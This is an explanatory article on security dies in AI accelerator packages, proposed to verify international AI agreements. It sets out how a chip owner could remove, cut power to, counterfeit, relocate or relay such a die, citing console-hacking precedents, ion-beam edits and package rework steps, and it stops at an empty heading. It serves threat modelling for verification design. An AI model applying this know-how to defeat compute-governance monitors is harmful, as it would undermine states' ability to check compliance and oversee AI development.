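# Removing, disabling or replacing a security die inside an AI chip package

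## What a security die is and how it is attached

A security die is a small, separate piece of silicon in the package of an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic behind AI models. It monitors or controls the accelerator and signs statements about it. An accelerator looks like one chip from the outside, but its package usually contains several pieces of silicon, called dies or chiplets, wired to one another. The largest, the compute dies, do the AI calculations. Researchers have proposed adding a security die so that states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI without opening their data centres to foreign inspectors. Nobody has deployed one for that purpose. The scheme would have to work even though the state being checked would own the accelerators, keep them in its own buildings, and be able to work on them in its own laboratories.

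### Why rival states might want one

The fullest version of the idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from a coordination problem. Major states hesitate to restrict their own AI development without assurance that their competitors are doing the same, but the transparency this requires could expose national secrets and give rivals technology. A neutral inspector who reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would solve this, but it is hard to find one whom all the major powers would trust with that access.

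They propose giving the inspector's job to hardware. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to the data and instructions going in and out, and signs claims about them with a secret key. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and wipes the key if someone breaks in. Guarantee processors on many accelerators can combine their claims, so a state could prove that a training run stayed under an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount. The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the accelerator if its owner skipped a quarterly firmware update.

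A state has no reason to trust a security processor that its rival built and that it cannot inspect, so the design has to be open. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that outsiders can audit a dedicated processor far more easily than a whole accelerator, because it is smaller and simpler and its designers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Auditors could then pick finished chips at random, scan them, and compare the scans with the published design. To recheck the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the processor would need only about 1/192 of Blackwell's computing power.

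Here, a security die means a guarantee processor built as a "standalone chiplet", one of several forms that Petrie and Aarne suggest. The same circuits could instead go inside the compute die, into a memory stack, or onto a network card. Building them into the compute die would make it much harder for an attacker to alter their signals, which would never leave one piece of silicon. It would also make it harder to divert accelerators from the factory before they received their guarantee processor. But accelerator designs are proprietary, and deep integration makes outside audits difficult. A separate die is easier to audit, though someone might undo the joint that attaches it.

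*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that a factory made the chip it was supposed to make, and finds no single technique sufficient. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites that survey and lists die substitution at the packaging stage among the attacks that no later patch could repair. It proposes recording the whole cluster's traffic instead of relying on a jointly trusted chip, using passive optical splitters to keep the untrusted equipment observable.

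### How far the idea has got

Aarne and Petrie (2025) call flexHEG "a proposed technology" in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and that description was still accurate in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates signing trustworthy statements about AI workloads, to the standard a treaty would need, as "requires R&D". An earlier version of the cluster-traffic paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), lists chiplets that monitor memory traffic among its proposed solutions.

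No prototype of a security die inside an accelerator package appears to have been made public by December 2026, so evidence on how such a die could be removed has to come from ordinary dies in similar packages. Existing prototypes are of related hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power consumption from outside. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, covered protecting hardware from physical attack with flexHEG in mind. TamperSec is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h on LessWrong. A team listed in the PL Network directory reports having demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof compute hardware.

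Deployment would be slow in any case. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

### Inside an accelerator package

The package sits on a circuit board. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* gives the dimensions of AMD's MI300X accelerator package as 76.8 by 72.0 by 4.9 millimetres. *Fine Pitch Flip Chip Technology* (Perfecto, 2025) describes the layers of a typical package of this kind. Solder balls 0.8 millimetres wide connect the board to the underside of the substrate, a stiff laminate that carries power and signals. Solder bumps about 100 micrometres wide connect the top of the substrate to the interposer, a thin wiring layer, often made of silicon, with vertical metal connections running through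 it.

The compute dies sit on the interposer beside stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement a 2.5D package. Micro-bumps, which are solder joints about 16 to 30 micrometres wide, connect each die to the interposer. Nvidia's Rubin is a current example. HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip* describes a package with 288 gigabytes of memory and two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

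A hardened resin called underfill fills the gaps around the solder. Silicon expands by about 2.7 parts per million for each degree of warming and the laminate by about 16, so every change of temperature strains the joints between them, and the underfill spreads the load. It also holds the die in place, so melting the solder is not enough to free it. In Perfecto's assembly sequence, the manufacturer joins the dies to the interposer, adds underfill and a moulding compound, and grinds the top flat. The finished block then goes onto the substrate with a second layer of underfill. A security die on the interposer would be attached in the first step and end up embedded in the same resin as the compute die.

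A 3D package stacks dies on one another. The dies can again be joined by micro-bumps, or by hybrid bonds, in which the insulating surfaces and copper pads of two dies fuse directly, without solder. Many products combine these methods. *AMD Instinct™ MI300X Accelerator*, a conference paper on that chip's packaging, describes a single package that has memory stacks with micro-bumps, a silicon interposer and hybrid bonding.

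| Joint | What it connects | Typical spacing, centre to centre | Joints per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder ball | Package to circuit board | 1.2 mm | 0.7 |
| Solder bump | Interposer to substrate | 165 µm | 37 |
| Micro-bump | Die or memory stack to interposer | 40–55 µm | 330–625 |
| Hybrid bond | Die to die in a stack | under 10 µm | over 10,000 |

The spacings in the table are Perfecto's, and the densities are calculated from them, assuming the joints form a square grid. Other designs use somewhat different spacings. UCIe, an industry standard for links between dies, allows 25 to 55 micrometres in 2.5D packages, according to SNIA's *Updates on UCIe Technology* (2024). The UCIe Consortium expects the spacing of hybrid bonds to shrink from 9 micrometres to less than 1. SemiAnalysis reports an Intel test package that mixes spacings of 110, 55 and 36 micrometres. A security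 die 3 millimetres on a side, with joints across its whole face, would have about 3,000 micro-bumps at a spacing of 55 micrometres, or about 90,000 hybrid bonds at 10 micrometres.

### Where the security die could sit

The simplest place for a security die is beside the compute die, where the memory stacks already are, attached by micro-bumps. This requires the least work from the manufacturer, particularly for a design like Rubin that does not stack its compute dies. The drawback is that the security die receives only the signals that the package's wiring carries to it.

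A security die stacked on top of the compute die could have thousands of direct connections to it through hybrid bonds. The security die would also sit between the hottest silicon in the package and the cooler, which must remove up to 1,200 watts on Nvidia's B200.

A security die beneath the compute die could be part of the path that data must take. AMD already builds packages with this layout. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes eight compute dies on top of two larger dies, which hold cache memory and the internal network, with further dies alongside for outside connections. The interposer could also act as the security die if it contained working circuits as well as wires. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) favour this arrangement in *2.5D Root of Trust*. They report that most designs for a root of trust (the component on which all other security checks rest) in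 a 2.5D package use a separate chiplet, which a malicious neighbour can route its traffic around. An interposer carries everything that passes between dies. It can also be made with older technology that a trusted domestic factory could run, and on a 64-core processor design the checking reduced performance by about 4 percent on average. However, their design is meant to stop a dishonest chip supplier, and their figures don't show whether it would stop an owner who can take the package apart.

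The security die could also sit in or near the memory stacks. Petrie and Aarne like this position because the memory holds the state of the AI workload. But a die that has to pass or check all the memory traffic would need to handle about 3 terabytes per second on Nvidia's H100, compared with 128 gigabytes per second on the link that leads out towards the wider network.

### Attestation

Wherever the die sits, a verifier in another country checks it through attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity or state with a secret key it holds. Attestation is already in use. AMD (2024), in a white paper on chiplets, lists identification and attestation among the tasks an individual chiplet can perform. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI developers, calls for accelerators that use attestation to prove their identity and configuration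 to remote parties, so that the verifier does not have to trust the computer the accelerator is plugged into. Attestation by a security die would have four steps.

1. The die generates a pair of matching keys from random numbers. The secret half is the device key, and it never leaves the die. The other half is public.
2. The manufacturer enters the public key in a register. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state monitoring production publish its own copy, so that anyone can compare the copies and notice a discrepancy.
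3. When the verifier wants an answer, it sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
4. The die attaches its statement to the challenge, signs the two together with the device key, and returns the result. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the register.

The verifier sends a challenge *c*, the die returns a message *m* with the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *c* ‖ *m*), and the verifier computes Verify(*pk*, *c* ‖ *m*, *s*). Here *sk* is the secret device key, *pk* is the matching public key, and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The check succeeds only if *s* was made with *sk* and neither *c* nor *m* has changed since. Using a fresh challenge each time prevents replay, in which the owner records one truthful answer and sends it again every week. A challenge of 256 random bits is so unlikely to repeat that a stored answer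 is useless.

### Physically unclonable functions

All of this depends on the device key staying secret, but a key in permanent memory is a physical pattern that sufficiently good equipment may be able to read while the chip is off. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. This circuit turns random manufacturing variation into a fingerprint or key that is hard to copy. A common kind uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most chips. Each SRAM cell is designed to be symmetrical, but tiny differences between its transistors make it tend to start as 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The pattern across thousands of cells is nearly the same at every start and different on every die. Error correction removes the few cells that are inconsistent, and the circuit computes the key from the rest.

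A PUF can also extend beyond the silicon. Petrie and Aarne describe one that measures a conductive mesh in the wall of an enclosure, so that cutting the wall changes the measurements and destroys the key. They also note that once the circuit has rebuilt the key for use, the key passes along wires and through registers, where an attacker with microprobes or a laser might read it.

A valid signature shows that something with access to a registered key answered a new challenge. The register connects that key to a security die that left a factory on a certain date, and a PUF can connect it to a particular piece of silicon. But the agreement is about the compute die, which did not sign anything. Because the verifier sees only signed answers, it could not tell if the security die were on a laboratory bench and the accelerator were running without it, unless the makers had paired the two dies, for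 example with keys that each checks in the other.

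## Setting out the attacker's routes, including switching the die off

An owner who wants to use an accelerator in a way the agreement forbids can remove its security die, switch it off in place, replace it with a counterfeit, move it somewhere else, or leave it working and relay its answers. These five routes differ in how much work they need inside the package and in what the verifier receives afterwards.

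### The five routes

To remove the security die, the owner has to break the joints and resin around it without damaging the compute dies, the memory stacks or the wiring underneath. Removal leaves a gap in the package, and the accelerator then has to run without the die. Attestations stop because nothing left in the package holds the device key.

Switching the die off leaves it in place but cuts its power, its monitoring signals, or its ability to stop or slow the compute die. To the verifier, a die without power looks the same as a missing one. A die that has lost only its monitoring signals still has power and a key, so it keeps signing reports. It receives only what the package's internal network delivers, as Williams and colleagues note, so it could report that the accelerator was idle while the accelerator ran at full load.

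To substitute a die, an attacker must remove the original and attach a new one to the same joints, and both steps are delicate. The counterfeit may then have to pass separate checks by the compute die and the verifier. The verifier's check depends on the key. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards in *SoK* and concluded that an attacker must learn a real key to replace a component that authenticates itself.

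An owner who cannot extract the key can try to move the genuine die to a laboratory bench or another package. Both the die and the accelerator it came from have to survive the separation. The owner must also feed the die plausible data about a running accelerator, perhaps by connecting it to a second one that runs harmless jobs.

A relay attack requires no work inside the package. The verifier's challenges already travel through the owner's network, and the owner forwards them to wherever the genuine die is. Each die has its own key, so it cannot respond in place of another registered die. But a relay can hide a package's location, or let the owner use a machine with a working security die to respond on behalf of an accelerator that never had one.

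*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes location checks that measure how quickly a chip answers a challenge from a server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a correct answer within 2 milliseconds proves that the security die is within 300 kilometres of the server. The compute die could still be in another country if the owner has separated the two.

| Route | What it needs | Does the chip still compute? | Do attestations still arrive? |
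|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the die | Separation that leaves the rest of the package working | Only if the compute die runs without it | No |
| Cut its power | Access to its power supply | Only if the compute die runs without it | No |
| Cut its signals or authority | Access to the wires it uses to monitor or control | Yes, unless the compute die checks those wires | Yes, but they may be false |
| Replace it with a counterfeit | Separation, a new joint and, to convince the verifier, a registered key | Only if the compute die accepts the counterfeit | Yes, but the verifier rejects them without a registered key |
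| Move the genuine die | Separation that leaves both dies working, and plausible data for the moved die | Only if the compute die runs without it | Yes, signed with the genuine key |
| Relay its answers | A data link, and a verifier that does not check where answers come from | Yes | Yes, signed with the genuine key |

### Covert and overt attackers

The owner's choice of routes depends on whether it minds being detected. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert attackers, who want to cheat while appearing to comply, from overt attackers, who break the agreement openly and want working chips. They treat a company under domestic regulation as covert. It might tamper with a few accelerators and tell inspectors that it had lost them, but it could tell only a few trusted employees the truth, because any of them might report it. Larger groups do sometimes keep such secrets, and they cite the Volkswagen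 emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees. They think a state could put hundreds of specialists on covert work, or thousands on an overt effort to unlock its whole stock of chips.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had earlier divided the settings into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. It suggests that tamper evidence, meaning that any interference leaves lasting marks, could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware.

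Tamper evidence works by deterrence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its definition of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary refrains from cheating when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the expected gain. If being caught would cost a state ten times what it stood to gain, any chance of detection above 10 percent would be enough. Tamper evidence raises *p*. But an overt attacker has already accepted *C*, so raising *p* makes no difference. Even a covert attacker may go ahead if it expects a decisive advantage, since *G* could then exceed any penalty that other states would impose.

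A state could also start covertly and act openly later, practising on a few accelerators it had reported as broken and then using the method on all the others on the day it left the agreement. Similarly, a commenter in *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU*, an online forum discussion, argues that even if chips destroy themselves when they detect tampering, training a frontier model takes so many chips that an attacker can lose some and still have enough while looking for a method that works.

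This limits what the verifier can expect from inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers by resources into companies, well-funded non-state groups and states. Its standard for states is that tampering should leave evidence others can find later, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. That standard suits a state that wants to remain in the agreement, but it would not stop a departing state from using its accelerators. To prevent that use, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

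An overt attacker needs the chip to compute but does not need its attestations. If the compute die runs without the security die, the attacker can remove the security die or, probably more easily, cut its power. Otherwise, the attacker has to supply a substitute that the compute die accepts, but the substitute does not have to convince anyone abroad.

A covert attacker also has to keep believable attestations arriving from every accelerator, or have an excuse for each one that stops sending them. That rules out simply removing the die from more than a few chips. To tamper with more, the attacker has to feed the die false signals, build a counterfeit with a registered key, or keep the genuine die producing attestations somewhere else.

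### Switching the die off in place

An owner can switch the security die off without opening the package by cutting its power at the circuit board, provided the die has a separate supply there. If it shares a supply with the compute die, cutting that supply turns off both, so the owner has to cut the security die's connection inside the package to disable it alone. Harrison and colleagues estimate that features on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times the size of those on a chip, which makes tampering with the board much cheaper. They also note that cryptography can protect a message between two processors but not a power line or a plain control wire, because neither can carry a signature.

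No public test covers a security die, but there is a long record of owners attacking their own video game consoles. Harrison and colleagues report that hackers of Microsoft's original Xbox found that grounding one pin of the processor made it start from memory they could rewrite. On the Xbox 360, a very short pulse on the reset line made the processor skip a failed software check. Microsoft removed board wires the hackers had used for timing, but the hackers found other ways in. The final version of the board stopped the attack with random delays, repeated checks and better filtering of the reset line on the processor itself.

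A security die that controlled the accelerator through a single "permission to run" wire would have a similar weakness. An attacker who held that wire at the right voltage could run the accelerator without the die's permission, while the die stayed powered and kept signing. Petrie and Aarne prefer what they call an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. Cutting the interlock's power would also cut that path, so the attacker would have to build a bypass. If the interlock encrypted the traffic between accelerators, the bypass would also need the encryption keys.

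Current accelerators are a poor guide to how well a security die would withstand physical attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to withstand. A RAND report cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the existing security features of Nvidia's H100 do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

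### Running on or stopping

If the security die stops communicating, the compute die keeps running in a fail-open design and stops in a fail-closed one. An overt attacker can defeat a fail-open design with any method of cutting off the security die's communication, so such a design can provide evidence of compliance but cannot enforce it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the most detailed fail-closed design, with security blocks inside the compute die. Petrie makes them stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each block holds a usage allowance.

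1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use of the chip.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Every authorised operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the piece of essential logic that it controls.

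A security die could use the same procedure, but if the circuit that stops the accelerator is in the compute die, that circuit needs some sign that the security die is still there. An attacker could easily imitate a steady voltage or a regular pulse. A fresh cryptographic answer is much harder to imitate, but the compute die then needs a key or some other way to check it, which ties the two dies together.

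Intermediate designs leave the chip running at a reduced level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a licensing scheme from RAND in which a chip falls back to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimum level of service that nobody could revoke. They find the level hard to choose because a high one would weaken enforcement and a low one would be almost worthless to the owner. Nobody could patch a security flaw in the fallback mode without the owner's cooperation.

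With either design, an observer abroad initially sees attestations stop. The cause could be a broken die, a failed network link or an attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one.

In a fail-open design, that investigation is urgent because the silent accelerator may still be training a model. Electricity use can help show whether it is running. If 1,000 accelerators of 1,200 watts each went silent and the hall's consumption did not fall by about 1.2 megawatts, they would probably still be running. In a fail-closed design, the silent accelerator should be idle, so continued power use would suggest that someone had bypassed the lock.

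Even a fail-closed design lets the accelerator run for a while after the last contact. Petrie and Aarne note that with three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. If the chip counts its operating cycles instead of using a clock, an owner could secretly leave it unused to save up running time. Petrie's design makes this harder because the chip loses its allowance of running time when the power goes off.

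### What a mistaken stop costs

Shorter licences and stricter checks leave an attacker less time, but they also stop honest users more often. Large training runs are already fragile. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

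Suppose each accelerator in such a cluster had a fail-closed security die, and that each die stopped its accelerator by mistake once every *T* days on average. For *N* accelerators running for *t* days, the expected number of false stops is

*N* × *t* / *T*.

With *N* = 16,000, *t* = 54 and *T* = 3,650 (one false stop per die in ten years), the result is 237 false stops, about half the number of interruptions Meta had. If each false stop held up the whole run for half an hour, the cluster would lose 118 of its 1,296 hours, or 9 percent. The table repeats the calculation for more reliable dies and for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the scale that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe as typical of frontier developers.

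| Average time between false stops, per die | Stops in 54 days, 16,000 accelerators | Time lost | Stops in 54 days, 100,000 accelerators | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 237 | 9% | 1,479 | 57% |
| 100 years | 24 | 0.9% | 148 | 6% |
| 1,000 years | 2 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.6% |

The half-hour is an assumption, and a cluster that could quickly switch to spare accelerators would lose less. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical scenarios, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with high-level political support. By that measure, one false stop per die per century would be acceptable in the smaller cluster and slightly too many in the larger one. If a false alarm destroyed the accelerator instead of pausing it, dies that each raised one false alarm every ten years would destroy about 1,600 of an owner's 16,000 accelerators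 a year.

A fail-open design shifts this burden to the verifier. At the same ten-year fault rate, faults would silence 237 dies in 54 days, and someone would have to investigate each one. That number would vary by about 15 either way by chance alone (the square root of 237), so the count would not reveal an owner who silenced another 15 dies on purpose.

Some failures, such as losing the link to the authoriser, would stop every accelerator at once. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which gives the owner time to restore contact by satellite or even carry the licences in on a storage device. Losing all the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. States may object to the arrangement even if it never fails. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main obstacle to remote disablement is political,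 because many states would not accept a foreign authority being able to turn off their computers.

### Before assembly, during assembly and after delivery

So far the attacker has been an owner with a finished accelerator, but the same state might get to the dies earlier.

Before assembly, the security die and the compute die are still separate, so an attacker doesn't have to detach one from the other. An attacker could divert compute dies before they receive a security die, or swap the security dies for counterfeits on their way to the packaging plant. A diverted compute die would never appear on the register. To use it, the attacker would still need memory stacks and an advanced packaging line, and the die would have to run without a security die, so a fail-closed design helps here too.

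Interference can start even earlier, in the design. Petrie and Aarne warn that states subject to verification may take part in designing the hardware. One of them might steer the others towards an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Ilhan and colleagues therefore begin their threat model at the design stage.

A dishonest packaging plant could attach a counterfeit die during assembly with new joints and fresh resin, so an inspector would find no signs of rework. ACM Queue (2020) places counterfeiting and assembly attacks in the assembly, distribution and second-hand stages of the supply chain, and notes that malicious circuits can enter at any stage of manufacturing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because one change at the design, factory or packaging stage can spread through a whole production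 run. An attacker who waits until delivery has to work on accelerators one at a time.

After delivery, the owner has privacy and plenty of time but has to work on a finished package. How good the work must be depends on the aim. Harrison and colleagues distinguish attacks that only have to succeed once, on the attacker's desk, from those that must keep working after the device goes into service. An owner who wants to read out a key can destroy the accelerator in the process, but one who wants to run it without the security die needs the altered accelerator to survive months of heat and power cycles in a data centre. Ordinary repairs give the owner a reason to take accelerators out of service, and Petrie and Aarne want maintenance rules that prevent anyone from using repairs as cover for tampering.

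A check at one of these times does not cover the others. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, an article that promotes security products from the chip company Rambus, says someone could swap a chiplet anywhere in the supply chain. It recommends that each chiplet prove its identity at assembly and again after every reset or loss of power. The repeated check would catch a die swapped in after delivery if it lacked the right key, but not a compromised die that received a valid key at the factory.

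### The case for putting the security circuits on the compute die

Most of these routes exist because the security die is a separate piece of silicon. The original post in *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU* argues for putting both on one piece of silicon. Its author had heard from chip engineers that even a state might find it hard to change a chip's logic without breaking the chip, and thought a single chip more promising than relying on tamper protection to hold two chips together.

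Petrie's design takes the idea furthest by scattering thousands of security blocks across the compute die. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as addition or routing data. An attacker has no single part to detach, and would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie's ambitious goal is for the design to withstand a state that openly tries to unlock its chips.

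Others are less sure that editing a chip is so difficult. One participant in the forum discussion estimated that a single edit with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at very small scales, would probably cost less than $1,000, though Petrie's design would require thousands of edits per chip. The participant favoured attacking the chip from the back, where it usually has no protective wiring, but thought it would be simpler to read out a key, or to replace a separate security chip on the H100's circuit board with a counterfeit. This supports the original post's worry about separate parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises a different doubt, that 40,000 transistors may be too few once each block has its own defences against glitches and power analysis. A separate processor is a single point of failure, but its designers can concentrate their defences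 around it.

The main argument for a separate die is that a rival state could inspect it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for this kind of monitoring. Scattering security blocks across the compute die makes auditing harder. Petrie says auditors would have to examine the chip's layout to make sure that every path for computation and data passes through several blocks. That means examining the whole proprietary compute die, whereas auditors could study a separate die largely on its own.

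As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the security circuits in a distinct block on the compute die and publishing the block's design. Auditors could inspect the block, but they would still have to trust the maker about the wiring around it. Another compromise keeps the separate security die and adds a small lock to the compute die that opens only for the security die paired with it. An attacker would then have to alter the compute die as well. Without such a lock, the security of a separate die depends largely on how hard it is to remove.

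## Judging whether a die on micro-bumps can be replaced

Micro-bumps attach a die with solder, which melts when reheated, so a technician can in principle remove the die. According to SemiAnalysis, the factory coats the interposer with flux (a chemical that cleans the metal), places the logic and memory dies on their pads, and bakes the whole wafer until the solder joins them. In a finished package, underfill and moulding compound also hold the die in place, usually beneath a lid, so reheating the solder is not enough to free it. An attacker who gets through all of this and wants to fit another die must then repeat much of the factory's work on a used part.

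### Three levels of rework

Rework means removing a part after assembly and attaching another in its place. How hard this is depends on which part is removed.

A whole package on a circuit board is the easiest to replace, because its solder balls are large and widely spaced and the dies inside it stay in place. In *AN-1448*, a note for customers, the chip maker Analog Devices tells them to replace a defective package by heating it until the solder melts, lifting it off and attaching a new one. Chinese repair and conversion shops also work mostly with whole packages.

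Underfill resin makes even this job difficult. According to I-Connect007, a trade publication on circuit boards, the resin softens and expands before the solder melts, and the pressure squeezes solder out of neighbouring joints. Prying the part loose can tear pads off the board. Another I-Connect007 article says that the work can push neighbouring components off their pads, and that removing the resin can take so long that the repair is not worth its cost.

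The next level is a die on a substrate. Cloutier, Danovitch and Foisy, in *Electrically Testing Non-underfilled Flip Chip Assemblies*, call replacing such a die "arduous if not impossible" once underfill is present. Manufacturers did replace dies on older ceramic modules that had no underfill. Ceramic expands by only about 6 parts per million per degree, far less than the laminates that have largely replaced it, so its joints needed underfill less. Goh, Ng and Mui (2003), working at AMD, reported that conventional underfill could not be reworked after curing and that manufacturers often threw faulty packages away. They tested two resins designed to be removable, which the maker of a security die would have no reason to use.

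A security die on an interposer belongs to a third level, where the joints are only 40 to 55 micrometres apart. No published study appears to report replacing a die in a finished accelerator package and getting the package to work again. *Planarity-tolerant fine-pitch reworkable interconnections with sharp protrusions and microbumps* (2015), an IBM conference paper, states that fine-pitch connections in 3D stacks "lack rework solutions". IBM therefore designed a separable joint in which sharp metal tips press into solder bumps at room temperature, so engineers can test two pieces of silicon together and pull them apart if the test fails. An earlier IBM paper, *3D chip stacking with C4 technology* (2008), also demonstrated rework of a chip stack using a temporary attachment.

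| What comes off | Joint spacing | Public record of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Package from circuit board | About 1.2 mm | Routine, but much harder with underfill |
| Die from substrate | 165–186 µm | Done on ceramic without underfill; special resins tested |
| Die from interposer | 40–55 µm | None found for a finished accelerator package |

The lack of published studies is only weak evidence that the die can't be replaced, since a state laboratory that had done it probably wouldn't publish. Manufacturers' behaviour is better evidence. Design & Reuse relays an analyst's complaint about the "high scrap costs" of interposer packages. A manufacturer has the design files, the right machines and an expensive package to save, so if it still scraps faulty packages, replacing one die is probably either unreliable or uneconomic. An attacker, though, can accept a lower success rate and doesn't have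 to guarantee the result to a customer.

### Opening the package

The lid comes off first. If removing it breaks a piece off a die, the crack may be visible or the accelerator may fail to start. The lid carries heat to the cooler, so if it fits poorly when it goes back on, a hot spot shows up later.

The moulding compound is below it. *Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages* (Hunt, Bader and colleagues, 2021) describes how hard it is to remove this resin without damaging the metal on the interposer or laminate. The team was looking for a broken connection in wiring that ran around the interposer's edge. One plasma treatment removed the resin within hours but damaged the wiring they wanted to examine. A gentler plasma cleared a single edge in about 11 hours and left the interposer's surface intact. This is good evidence that a well-equipped laboratory can expose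 an interposer without ruining it. But the team cleared resin beside the dies, not underneath one, and the package only had to carry a test signal afterwards.

The underfill beneath the security die is harder to reach. If the gap is 20 micrometres high and the die is 3 millimetres wide, anything that dissolves the resin from the sides has to travel 1.5 millimetres to the centre, or 75 times the height of the gap. It could also damage the neighbouring dies' underfill. Pulling the die off while the resin still holds it strains the pads and the thin insulating layers beneath them. A torn pad is visible under a microscope and leaves an open circuit that new solder cannot easily repair, because the metal it would bond to is gone.

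An attacker could grind the die away in place, which avoids melting the solder and may be enough to get a fail-open accelerator running without supervision. Grinding destroys the die, so it doesn't help someone who wants to move the genuine die elsewhere, and someone installing a counterfeit would still have to clean the pads.

### Heat, bending and dirt

Melting the solder under one die puts the others at risk. Silicon conducts heat well, so the interposer spreads it sideways towards the memory stacks, whose joints probably use similar solder. If those joints melt while resin surrounds them, the expanding resin can push solder out of place, as it does on circuit boards. This may cause an open circuit, a short between neighbouring joints, or a memory channel that returns errors when the accelerator starts. Semiconductor Digest describes engineers using X-ray microscopes to find open micro-bumps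 between a memory stack and an interposer, so an attacker could at least learn what went wrong. Small cracks might appear only after weeks of heating and cooling in service.

Heating also bends the package. Lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C or above, roughly 200 degrees above room temperature. Cloutier and colleagues give expansion rates of 2.5 parts per million per degree for silicon and 17 to 20 for laminate. At those rates, 25 millimetres of laminate would lengthen by about 73 to 88 micrometres more than the same length of silicon, which is more than the distance between adjacent micro-bumps. The joints and resin resist this movement, so the package bends instead. Yip, Tsai and colleagues, engineers at MediaTek, list bending, cracked underfill and peeling moulding compound among the main problems of large 2.5D packages, even without any attempt to take them apart. An attacker might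 find a cracked interposer or open joints near the corners.

After the die is removed, old solder and resin remain on thousands of pads. A particle 20 micrometres across can hold a new die away from its pads, so poor cleaning tends to show up as a patch of open joints. Scraping harder to remove the residue can damage the pads.

The new die then has to line up with the pads and sit level. An alignment error of half the joint spacing could connect each bump to the wrong pad or to two pads at once, although molten solder helps by pulling the die towards its proper position. Tilt is a particular problem because the joints are so short. One degree of tilt raises one edge of a 3-millimetre die by 52 micrometres, more than twice the height of a 20-micrometre joint. Cloutier and colleagues measured the effect of tilt on larger joints, about 65 micrometres high, by pressing on dies that had no underfill.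 Level pressure shortened the joints to about 55 micrometres. When the pressure was about 3.5 degrees off level, joints on one side shrank to 26 micrometres and those on the other stretched to 76, and the worst cases showed cracks. Commercial bonding machines place dies accurately enough for micro-bumps, so a state with its own packaging industry would probably find placing the die easier than removing the resin.

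Cloutier and colleagues also concluded from the same experiments that normal electrical testing does not harm joints without underfill. An attacker could therefore test the replacement before adding new underfill and try again if it failed, but each attempt would heat the memory stacks and wear the pads again.

### Die replacement in particle detectors

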